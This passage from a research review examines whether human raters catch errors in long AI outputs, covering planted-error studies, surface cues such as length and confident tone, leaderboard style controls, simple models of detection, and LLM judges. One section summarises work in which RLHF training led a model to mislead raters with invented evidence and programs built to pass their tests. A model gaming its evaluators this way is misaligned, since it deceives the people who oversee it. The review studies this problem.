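The rater finds a smaller share of the errors in longer texts but more errors in total. Their verdict on the whole text is also right more often because, as in the many-claims model, nearly every long text contains an error. A researcher who wants to know whether people read long texts less carefully needs the share of errors found, but the number missed matters more to someone who plans to rely on the text.

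Errors may also be more common where raters read least. In the unaltered biographies, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence had support, compared with 90.8% in the rest of the text. De Langis and colleagues' raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of chatbot responses. If people read biographies the same way, they could find a smaller share of the errors in longer texts, even if they read the sentences they don't skip as carefully as they would in a shorter text.

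### Planted errors in short explanations

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people's accuracy depends on the length of an AI explanation. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question asked whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each question came with a step-by-step explanation from GPT-5 that ended with a yes or a no. The participants judged whether the model's response was correct.

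Eight explanations were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The explanations were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers sorted them by length into three groups. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations rejected | 24.5% (13–42%) | 54.2% (36–71%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |
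| Correct explanations accepted | 71.5% (53–85%) | 81.1% (72–88%) | 79.5% (54–93%) |

Each wrong explanation had one planted error, so the first row is close to an error detection rate, though participants could reject a wrong explanation for some other reason. They rejected 28.5% of the correct short explanations, a slightly higher share than of the wrong ones, so their verdicts didn't distinguish correct short explanations from wrong ones. They rejected wrong explanations more often than correct ones by 35 percentage points at medium length and by 10 points for long explanations.

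The data are too few to give much confidence in Friedman and colleagues' suggestion that medium explanations may be a "sweet spot", although they had predicted that people would do best at this length. If the seven wrong explanations were spread evenly, each group had only two or three, so one unusually hard question could change a group's result considerably. The split may have been less even, because the interval for long correct explanations is nearly as wide as one would expect if 24 people had judged a single explanation.

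The published intervals also allow a rough test of the gaps between groups. The gap between medium and short wrong explanations is about 2.3 times its standard error, the gap between medium and long ones is about 1.8 times, and the gap between short and long ones is only half. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people did worse on the longest explanations than on the shortest.

The main problem is that each question came with an explanation of only one length, and more participants wouldn't have solved it. The questions with medium explanations may have been easier. The researchers' statistical model allows questions to differ in difficulty, but with so few questions per group it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. Friedman and colleagues recommend that future studies set the length deliberately (to 50, 100 and 150 words, for example) and keep the information the same.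 They also note that longer explanations took longer to read, so they can't separate the effect of more text from the effects of reading time or fatigue.

The planted errors were also unlike most errors in a long answer, because they were always in the conclusion and contradicted the reasoning before it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Participants who worked out the answer on their own could compare it with the last line and skip the reasoning. In a research report, a false number could be on any page, so the rater has to search for it, which should get harder as the text grows. Even the longest explanation, at 150 words, was shorter than a chatbot answer of several paragraphs.

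Layout can also affect whether people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people worked solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step. The solutions averaged about four steps.

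Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones. But they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step solutions, and they more often marked correct solutions as wrong in the formats they preferred. A plan adds words as well as structure, so length may be part of the reason. Long AI answers also usually have more headings and sections than short ones, so a researcher who compares them without controlling for layout could mistake an effect of structure for an effect of length.

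The cleanest test would keep the error the same and change only the amount of text around it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) did this with AI models, which looked for the same error either in a whole scientific paper or on the one page that contained it. The same comparison would work with people, although the choice of errors would matter. A person can spot a wrong calculation on a single page but may have to read the whole paper to notice that something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all deletions.

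### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment doesn't show that answer length caused the increase.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long text from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Raters had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests.

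For the QuALITY questions, the researchers trained the model with either an automated reward based on people's earlier judgements of answers to such questions or a reward based on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs before and after training. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

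| | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues found that false approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which they write as percentages in their abstract. In relative terms, false approvals became 50% to 62% more common. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of all QuALITY answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

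The raters weren't especially careless. After a trial, the researchers had dropped 10 of 45 candidates for the QuALITY task and 10 of 20 for the programming task, including people who simply agreed with the model. The raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

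Wen and colleagues don't report the average length of the arguments or programs, and they didn't test whether length made raters miss errors. In one of their examples, about open-access journals, the original model's argument is about 100 words long and the trained model's is more than 150. Most of the longer argument consists of invented quotations with statistics. The rater said the statistics were convincing, so the same amount of vague text might not have convinced anyone.

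The researchers attributed the effect on QuALITY to more convincing invented evidence, more consistent arguments and subtler mistakes in reasoning. The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also passed more of the raters' own tests. One program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Someone who checks a few easy citations in a long report could be misled in the same way.

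The raters' accuracy on QuALITY was low even before training, probably partly because the source texts were long. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes 15 minutes, and the raters had three. Even when the model's argument was short, they couldn't have checked a quotation properly without knowing where to look for it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training would produce such misleading answers. They found that the training code had cut the QuALITY texts so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the texts. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead.

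They then gave the full texts to a newer model and its reward model and made some other changes. In the one QuALITY setting they repeated, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They also found that the code limited programs to 384 tokens, so the programs can't have become very long, and they suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser and less readable code.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with human raters, so their criticism concerns why the model wrote misleading answers and doesn't challenge the measurements of people's accuracy. The raters did approve many more wrong answers to the same questions with the same time limit. If a researcher compares short answers from one model with long answers from another, accuracy could fall by 20 points entirely because one model is more persuasive.

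### Mistakes on single claims

People make many mistakes even when they judge one claim at a time, so splitting a long text into claims would not stop them from missing errors. This suggests that the amount of reading is not the only reason people miss errors in long texts.

The specialists in *DeepFact* got only 60.8% of the test claims right on their own, even though they had good conditions for the task. Each had published on the subject, chose the three reports they felt most confident about out of six, and knew that hidden test claims would affect their pay. They also reported high confidence in their verdicts. Huang and colleagues had modelled the false claims on real mistakes by AI systems, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or extending a finding to a field where it doesn't hold. An expert often can't detect such mistakes without finding and reading the right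 paper.

The later rounds, in which the experts reviewed an automated fact-checker's verdicts and evidence, suggest that finding the evidence was the main difficulty. The experts corrected 80% of their earlier wrong verdicts when the fact-checker was right, and kept 83% of their earlier right verdicts when it was wrong, so they could usually recognize better evidence when they saw it. When both had been wrong, on 11.2% of the claims, the experts never corrected the mistake.

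Splitting a report into claims doesn't make it quicker to check either. The experts' first pass took about two thirds of the time spent on the test claims. The whole project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, so if the first pass took the same share of that time, it took about 17 minutes per claim. At that pace, checking a report with 80 claims would take more than 22 hours.

Published datasets of human verdicts also contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested an automated fact-checker on Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims with human labels, and it disagreed with 18% of the labels. After reviewing these disagreements, they judged that the fact-checker was probably at fault for only 7 of those 18 percentage points. The other 11 included mistaken labels, but also ambiguous claims with no clear answer. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they would have missed any mistakes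 that the fact-checker shared with the human raters.

When people judge single claims, they seem more likely to overlook a contradiction than to imagine one. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed only the ones they disagreed about. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which the researchers take as a sign that contradictions are hard to find. Part of the imbalance could arise because there were more "consistent" labels to change. The discussion also couldn't reveal contradictions that both experts had missed.

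Raters can misjudge a single claim for reasons other than carelessness. *VERISCORE* (2024) examined nine claims on which raters hadn't fully agreed. Some disagreements came from simple slips, such as misreading a name. Others arose because raters interpreted the wording differently, the claim was long and complex, or a rater didn't see how indirect evidence supported it. Splitting a text into smaller claims can help when a claim is too long, but it won't help a rater see how indirect evidence supports a claim.

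Splitting can also remove context that raters need, as it did for Castilho's translators. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual claims in conversations, the labels that new raters agreed on differed from the original ones in 26.4% of turns. A small number of those turns had been labeled "unverifiable" but could be checked using the earlier conversation. A rater should therefore see the whole text even when judging one claim, which means splitting doesn't remove all of the reading.

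People judge single claims much more accurately when the evidence is easy to find. Krishna and colleagues' raters, who compared a summary with one story, judged 93% of clauses correctly. The *DeepFact* experts, who had to search the scientific literature, scored about 32 percentage points lower. The two sets of claims also differed in how many were false, so the gap isn't a precise measure of difficulty. But both groups judged one clause or sentence at a time, so longer outputs can't easily explain a gap that large. Long research reports tend to contain more specialist claims than short chatbot answers, so people might find a smaller share of the errors in the reports even if both texts had the same number of words.

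## Can raters agree more because they rely on surface features?

Raters who can't check a long text may judge it by surface cues such as length, layout or a confident tone. They could then agree more often while being right less often. Experiments show fairly clearly that raters respond to these cues, but less clearly that they all respond in the same way. No published study appears to measure whether raters rely on such cues more as texts get longer.

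### A model of shared cues

Suppose a rater's score for a text is

score = w × true quality + v × cue + noise

where every rater sees the same cue, but the noise is different for each rater. Quality, cue and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then

correlation between two raters = (w² + v²) / (w² + v² + 1)

correlation between a rater and true quality = w / √(w² + v² + 1)

Giving the cue more weight raises agreement and lowers accuracy. The table compares three kinds of rater, with illustrative weights.

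| | Judges content (w = 1, v = 0.3) | Relies on the cue (w = 0.4, v = 1.2) | Inattentive (w = 0.4, v = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The same, for the average of very many raters | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

If raters judged short texts by their content but relied on the cue in long ones, agreement would rise from 0.52 to 0.62, and a researcher who measured only agreement might conclude that long texts are easier to judge. Averaging many verdicts would help far less with raters who rely on the cue than with inattentive raters, as the last row shows.

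Raters who pay less attention to content don't agree more unless they also rely much more on the cue, as the last column shows. If w falls from 1 to 0.4, v has to rise from 0.3 to about 0.96 just to keep agreement at 0.52.

### Confident tone and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss errors. The researchers had language models from 2023 write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions that made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers labelled 300 examples of each error type themselves as a reference.

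Crowdworkers reported factual errors in fewer outputs than the researchers did. The difference was 5.3 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16.2 points for outputs written without special instructions and 22.3 points for authoritative ones. Crowdworkers also reported fewer outputs that misrepresented the request, by 7.9, 10.6 and 16.9 points respectively.

These shortfalls depend partly on how many errors there were to miss, so they aren't error detection rates. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so length changed along with tone. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers marked more. A cautious tone seems to have made the crowdworkers suspicious of correct statements.

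The reference labels are a weakness because they came from researchers who were testing this hypothesis. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

They also measured agreement, but only in an earlier experiment without the tone instructions, where AC1, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals to answer. They give no separate agreement figures for cautious and authoritative outputs, so we don't know whether crowdworkers, who were less accurate about authoritative outputs, also agreed more about them.

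The earlier experiment also suggests that raters' overall impression of a response can affect how they judge its accuracy. In some pairs, one response answered a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although an off-topic response is no less likely to be true. If the opening of a long report makes the same impression on all raters, they could agree about claims on later pages without checking them.

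### Long flawed answers against short correct ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) directly compared the effects of length and factual errors. GPT-4 answered each of 40 everyday questions in 12 versions, which were about 50 or 100 words long and differed in their factual or language errors. Wu and Aji corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. One answer with major errors, to a question about stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

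A group of 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons between versions, with ties allowed. Twenty "expert" raters judged 200 of the same comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated version should win more often.

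| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and experts did the opposite. By the Elo formula, a long answer with major errors should beat a short correct one 58% of the time with crowdworkers and 31% of the time with experts, if a tie counts as half a win. The experts' figure is uncertain because they made only about 33 comparisons per version. Each Elo rating from the experts therefore has a standard error of roughly 60 points, and the 137-point gap between the two versions is less than twice its standard error.

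Crowdworkers differed from experts more in their response to errors than in their preference for length. Among long answers, correct ones were 66 points ahead of those with major errors for crowdworkers, but 270 points ahead for experts. On average across the six kinds of answer, the long version was about 90 points ahead of the short one for crowdworkers and about 150 points ahead for experts, so the crowdworkers' mistake doesn't seem to come from an unusually strong preference for length. However, Wu and Aji found experts the least biased by a different measure, the share of individual choices that went to the longer answer.

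In the model, the crowdworkers would therefore have a lower w than the experts, not a higher v, and a lower w reduces agreement. Their ratings also spanned a narrower range (921 to 1091) than the experts' (832 to 1162), as expected if many of their choices were random or ties. The crowdworkers look more like inattentive raters with some preference for longer outputs than like raters who consistently rely on a cue.

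Wu and Aji don't report how often two crowdworkers agreed about the same pair, but they report a kappa of only 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts. In a further experiment, they asked about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers still rated short correct answers (963) hardly higher than short answers with major errors (955), so asking about accuracy separately didn't make them check for it.

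### Length and formatting in leaderboards

More recent evidence that style affects preferences comes from Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two answers from unnamed models. The usual ranking gives each model a strength and assumes that a visitor's choice depends on the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS (2024), the group that published the leaderboard's early analyses, added terms for style:

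chance of preferring answer A = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The coefficient γ measures how strongly a difference in style goes with visitors' choices, and the model strengths show how the ranking would look without that influence. Length is one of the style features, along with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The length difference is

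(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

The ranking changed when Arena controlled for length and formatting. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too*. Another leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

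These adjustments show that style and preference are correlated, but they can't show how much of the correlation comes from visitors' mistakes. Arena notes that its analysis is observational and that a cheerful tone, for example, may be correlated with better answers. Similarly, if better models write longer answers because they include more useful information, controlling for length removes some of their real advantage.

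Leaderboards that collect one vote per pair also can't measure agreement between raters. Most of the questions have no reference label to show whether a vote for a longer answer is right.

### Does reliance on cues increase with length?

A rise in agreement would hide a fall in accuracy on long texts only if raters relied more on surface cues as texts got longer. Measuring this would require estimating the effect of the same cue at several output lengths, which none of the studies of tone or style described so far did.

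Wu and Aji's experiment allows a rough comparison, but only between answers of about 50 and 100 words. Crowdworkers put correct answers 33 points above those with major errors when the answers were short and 66 points above them when they were long. For experts, the gaps were 197 and 270 points. These results don't suggest that raters paid less attention to errors in the longer answers, even though the same number of errors was spread over twice as many words. However, the increases are within the margin of error, and even the longer answers take only about half a minute to read.

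Arena's published method doesn't answer the question either. Its length feature is 0.33 for a pair of answers with 100 and 200 words, and also for a pair with 2,000 and 4,000 words. The method applies the same coefficient to both pairs, even if visitors read the short answers carefully and skim the long ones. Fitting separate style coefficients for short and long pairs would show whether the effect of style changes with length, at least for visitors who choose their own questions.

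In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), seven computer science graduate students read a model's long reasoning in response to harmful requests and predicted whether each final response would be safe, for example a refusal, or would give the harmful help. Automated evaluators supplied the reference labels for the 60 test items. One group of students also had 100 labelled examples to learn from.

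| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| F1 for safe responses | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 | 0.50 |

F1 here combines the share of safe responses the students identified with the share of their "safe" predictions that were correct. It is more informative than accuracy because up to 75% of the responses were unsafe, so someone who always predicted "unsafe" could have been right about as often as the students.

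Some students said they had used the length of the reasoning, or words such as "illegal", as a guide, but that neither consistently matched the outcome. Such cues are tempting when reading is slow, and one student estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours, or about seven minutes each.

Chan and colleagues think that students who saw examples did worse because the examples taught them misleading cues. If so, the cues didn't raise agreement, since kappa was much lower in that group. Each student may have found a different pattern in the examples. In the model, when raters give a shared cue a weight of 1.2, the correlation between them is 0.62, but it drops to 0.06 if each rater uses a different cue.

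However, with three or four people per group, one unusual student could account for much of the difference in kappa. The gaps in accuracy and F1 are smaller than the variation within the groups, and one student said they hadn't gone back to the examples. Chan and colleagues don't report human results by length. Their automated classifiers that read the reasoning performed slightly worse as it got longer.

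The mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues shows more directly how raters use a text, but not how this changes with length. Their raters agreed on 59% of choices between two chatbot responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had already read, most often the response they went on to choose. This rereading was associated with agreement, but going back and forth between the two responses was not.

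De Langis and colleagues found that raters who agreed had looked at 58% of the words on average, and raters who disagreed at 57%. If shared shortcuts were producing agreement, we might expect raters who agreed to have read less. Those who agreed spent their time on slightly more of the same words (an overlap of 16%, compared with 13%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Paying attention to the same words could also mean that both raters had found the passage that mattered.

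De Langis and colleagues didn't analyse agreement by text length. They gave each rater a set of pairs that averaged 300 to 350 words per trial, including the prompt, but individual trials ranged from 52 to 825 words. The data are public, so other researchers could test whether agreement changes over that range.

Hasty, careless scoring can also reduce agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), two people scored each Korean answer from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and scoring rules. Their scores differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. These disagreements often involved raters who had given several answers the same score within a very short time, or who had taken more than 1,000 seconds, possibly because they had lost concentration.

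### When cues help and when they conflict

Relying on a cue does less harm if the cue is related to quality. A longer answer often covers more of the question, so a rater who can't check every claim may do better by considering length. If the correlation between the cue and true quality is 0.5 instead of zero, the raters in the model who rely on the cue correlate at 0.57 with true quality, up from 0.25, and at 0.68 with each other. Raters who judge content still correlate better with true quality, at 0.74, but the difference is much smaller.

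That relation can weaken once developers train models on people's preferences, because a model can learn to produce the cue without the quality. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than models whose outputs people rated equally highly. They consider this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after a model had received such training, and convincing but invented evidence may have misled them in the same way.

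People also don't always prefer the longer text. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. In de Langis and colleagues' dataset, preferred responses averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130, a small difference compared with how much responses varied in length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) provides indirect evidence that people rely on length less than some automated judges do. It estimated which answer an automated judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet control for style, so if people had favoured length as much as the judge did, adjusting only the judge's ranking should have lowered the correlation.

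Cues lower agreement when raters have opposite preferences, as when one values completeness and another values conciseness, like some of the WebGPT crowdworkers. If one rater in the model weights the cue at 1.2 and the other at −1.2, their scores correlate at −0.49. Different cues can also favor different reports, for example when the shorter report has the better layout.

A cue that raters share can raise their agreement only if the texts differ in it. Two research reports may both be long, confident and full of headings and citations, so none of these features helps a rater choose between them. If the cue is identical in every report, the correlation between raters who rely on it drops from 0.62 to 0.14, because their ratings then have little in common except weak attention to content. As systems become more alike in style, greater reliance on style could therefore lower agreement about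 their reports.

### Telling the explanations apart

Pairs in which the cue favours the worse text are the best test of whether raters agree because they judge content or because they rely on the cue. The next table uses the same weights as before, and quality and the cue are still unrelated, but raters now choose between two texts.

| | Judges content | Relies on the cue | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
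| **The cue favours the better text** | | | |
| A rater chooses the better text | 81% | 85% | 70% |
| **The cue favours the worse text** | | | |
| A rater chooses the better text | 68% | 31% | 53% |
| Two raters agree | 63% | 65% | 53% |
| Two raters both choose the worse text | 14% | 51% | 23% |

When a surface cue favours the better text, raters who rely on it are right slightly more often than raters who judge content. A dataset made up mostly of such pairs, like *JudgmentBench*, would make raters who rely on the cue look very accurate.

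When the cue favours the worse text, the two groups still agree about equally often, but raters who rely on the cue mostly agree on the wrong answer. Agreement therefore has to be compared with a reference label that doesn't depend on the cue. In the model, accuracy on these pairs falls below 50% only if raters give the cue more weight than quality. Inattention alone brings accuracy closer to 50%.

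Wu and Aji's long answers with major errors and short correct answers form pairs of this kind. The answers' Elo ratings imply that crowdworkers would choose the correct one about 42% of the time, so an extra 50 words apparently outweighed several major errors. The results don't show how often two crowdworkers made the same wrong choice, or whether crowdworkers would choose the correct answer less often if the answers were 1,000 words long.

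If raters increasingly relied on a shared surface feature as texts got longer, accuracy would fall below 50% on pairs where that feature favors the worse text, while agreement held steady or rose. If they only paid less attention, both accuracy and agreement would approach 50%.

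## Is the decline gradual or sudden?

No published experiment appears to have measured people's accuracy at enough output lengths to show whether it declines gradually or suddenly. The closest one used explanations of 42 to 150 words and found the highest accuracy at medium length, which fits neither pattern. A simple model can show what would cause each pattern, and experiments on automated judges show what each looks like in real data, although the causes may be different in people.

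### What would cause each shape

Suppose a rater has T seconds for a text with n claims and divides the time equally among them. While looking at a wrong claim, the rater has the same chance of noticing the error in every second, and needs 30 seconds on average. Then

error detection rate = 1 − exp(−T / (30n))

The table gives the results for a rater with ten minutes (T = 600) when 5% of claims are wrong. The 30-second figure is illustrative.

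| | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 7.5 s |
| Errors present, on average | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Error detection rate | 86% | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| Errors found | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Errors missed | 0.07 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 3.12 |

The detection rate falls smoothly as the text gets longer. The number of errors found levels off just below one, because the rater spends 5% of the ten minutes, or 30 seconds, on wrong claims however long the text is. Going from 40 to 80 claims adds two errors, but the rater finds only 0.1 more.

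The time limit causes the whole decline. If the rater had 30 seconds per claim instead of a fixed total, the detection rate would be 63% at every length. A study that lets raters take as long as they need might therefore find no decline, even if a study with a time limit finds a large one.

The decline with length is also gradual if the rater checks the first 20 claims for 30 seconds each and ignores the rest, even though detection drops suddenly after the 20th claim within each long text. This rater finds 63% of the errors in a text of 20 claims, 32% at 40 and 16% at 80. This is closer to what de Langis and colleagues' raters did when they skipped the later parts of responses.

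The detection rate collapses suddenly only if the rater changes strategy. Suppose a rater with ten minutes checks no claims if there are less than 10 seconds for each, and goes by general impression instead. The detection rate then falls from 28% at 60 claims to zero at 61. The shortage of time alone doesn't cause this collapse, because the rater could still find some errors by checking only part of the text.

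Even when a rater gives up completely, accuracy may drop only modestly. Suppose the rater has to say which of two answers contains a planted error, and guesses if they haven't found it. Accuracy is then halfway between the detection rate and 100%, which gives 93%, 82%, 70% and 61% for the four columns of the table (counting the claims in both answers). A rater who has given up and always guesses scores 50%. At 80 claims, giving up therefore lowers accuracy by 11 points, about as much as going from 20 claims to 40.

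### Averages can hide a collapse

Researchers usually report accuracy averaged over a group, and raters probably differ in how much text they will put up with. Suppose each rater finds every error in texts up to a personal limit and none in longer texts. The limit is below 10 claims for 14% of raters, between 10 and 20 for 23%, between 20 and 40 for 24%, between 40 and 80 for 17%, and higher for the other 22%. The group's average detection rate is then 86% at 10 claims, 63% at 20, 39% at 40 and 22% at 80, as in the table, even though each rater's own rate drops from 100% to zero at their limit.

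The same construction works for any smooth decline, so a group average can't rule out sudden collapses in individual raters. To rule them out, researchers need several verdicts from each rater at each length. If every rater had ten errors to find in texts of 40 claims, about nine in ten raters in the gradual model would find between two and six. In the sudden-collapse model, 39% would find all ten and the rest would find none. With only one error per rater, the two models would produce the same data.

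A sudden drop in a group average is more informative than a gradual one, because it can only happen if many raters reach their limits at about the same length. A shared deadline could cause this.

### The same translations in longer pieces

Automated judges are easier to test than people because researchers can give them the same material in pieces of any size. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) did this with machine translations in which people had already marked the errors. The translations were English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, and came from a 2024 competition. The judges received them in segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, including the source text), as whole documents (507 tokens), and in random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The errors in the material were the same each time.

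The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Domhan and Zhu asked them to list every error and then used the weighted errors to rank the translation systems. Ranking accuracy was the share of system pairs for which a judge's ranking matched the ranking from human annotations.

As the pieces got longer, all three judges marked fewer errors in the same material. Ranking accuracy fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge can miss many errors and still rank systems correctly if it misses a similar share of each system's errors.

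When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged a whole document at once, its list of errors averaged about 300 tokens. When it judged the same document in segments, its lists added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the judges stopped listing errors early because chatbots rarely write long replies. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens. Much like the rater's ten minutes, a limit on reply length would make the number of errors reported level off while the number present kept growing.

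Showing the judges five examples of about the right length hardly helped. They marked only slightly more errors in long pieces, and ranking accuracy still fell. Two other remedies largely removed the effect:

- **One sentence at a time.** The judge had the full source and translation in view but assessed a single sentence per request. The number of errors became much more stable across lengths, and in long documents the marked passages overlapped better with those that people had marked.
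- **Training on several lengths.** Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o further on 43,307 annotated examples of all three sizes. It then marked a similar number of errors at each length and ranked systems well throughout.

The sentence-by-sentence result resembles Castilho's finding that translators agreed on adequacy about as well with the full text in view as without it, provided they scored each sentence separately. In both cases, much of the difficulty with long texts seems to come from asking raters to judge everything at once. However, raters who score only the sentences present can't penalize a translation for leaving one out.

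The experiment can't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden, because each length is about five times the one before. A steady fall between 507 and 2,713 tokens would look the same as a sudden one at 1,000. Five unrelated documents in a row also differ from one long report, in which later sections depend on earlier ones.

There is no sign of a decline at the scale of single sentences. *HIMATE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to mark errors in Chinese–English translations and grouped the sentences by length, with cutoffs at 12 and 27 tokens. With its method, F1 for the marked passages was 0.22 for the shortest group, 0.26 for the middle and 0.29 for the longest. F1 tends to rise when there are more errors to find, so this doesn't show that the model was better at finding errors in longer sentences.

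### Sudden drops in newer judges

Those judges all date from 2024. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gives results for newer ones on LongRewardBench, where each item has a long context and two candidate responses. A small judge, Kev-4B, chose the better response 78% of the time with contexts of about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens and kept falling, to 44% at 64,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout.

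This is the clearest contrast between a sudden fall and a flat line in any of these studies, but it isn't firm. The researchers could score only 216 items, 9 of them at the longest length. If the shorter lengths had about 50 items each, a 20-point drop would be only a little over twice its standard error. The lengths also refer to the context rather than the responses, so the result is more about source length than output length.

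On the same benchmark, two other judges, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, scored 0% at 64,000 tokens because they accept at most 32,000 and rejected items counted as wrong. They were right on 74% and 70% of the items they did answer. A study of people could show the same artificial collapse if it counted abandoned tasks as wrong verdicts.

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on six combined datasets with expert verdicts. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 in the earlier benchmarks they list. The table shows how often two of the judges matched the experts when given no rubric or reference answer.

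| Type of output | Average length in tokens | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | 3,053 | 62% | 71% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 59% | 53% |
| Systematic reviews | 4,764 | 51% | 41% |
| Research reports, new dataset | 10,131 | 51% | 36% |
| Research reports, DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 60% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys (content) | 28,758 | 75% | 33% |

GLM-5.1 was most accurate on the longest outputs and GPT-5.2 on the shortest, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether length made a difference. For worked reasoning, a judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. For most of the other tasks, it had to match the experts' preference between two outputs exactly, including ties, which is why some figures are below 50%. Comparing shorter and longer outputs within one dataset would be more informative because the task would be the same.

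### Disagreement among automated judges

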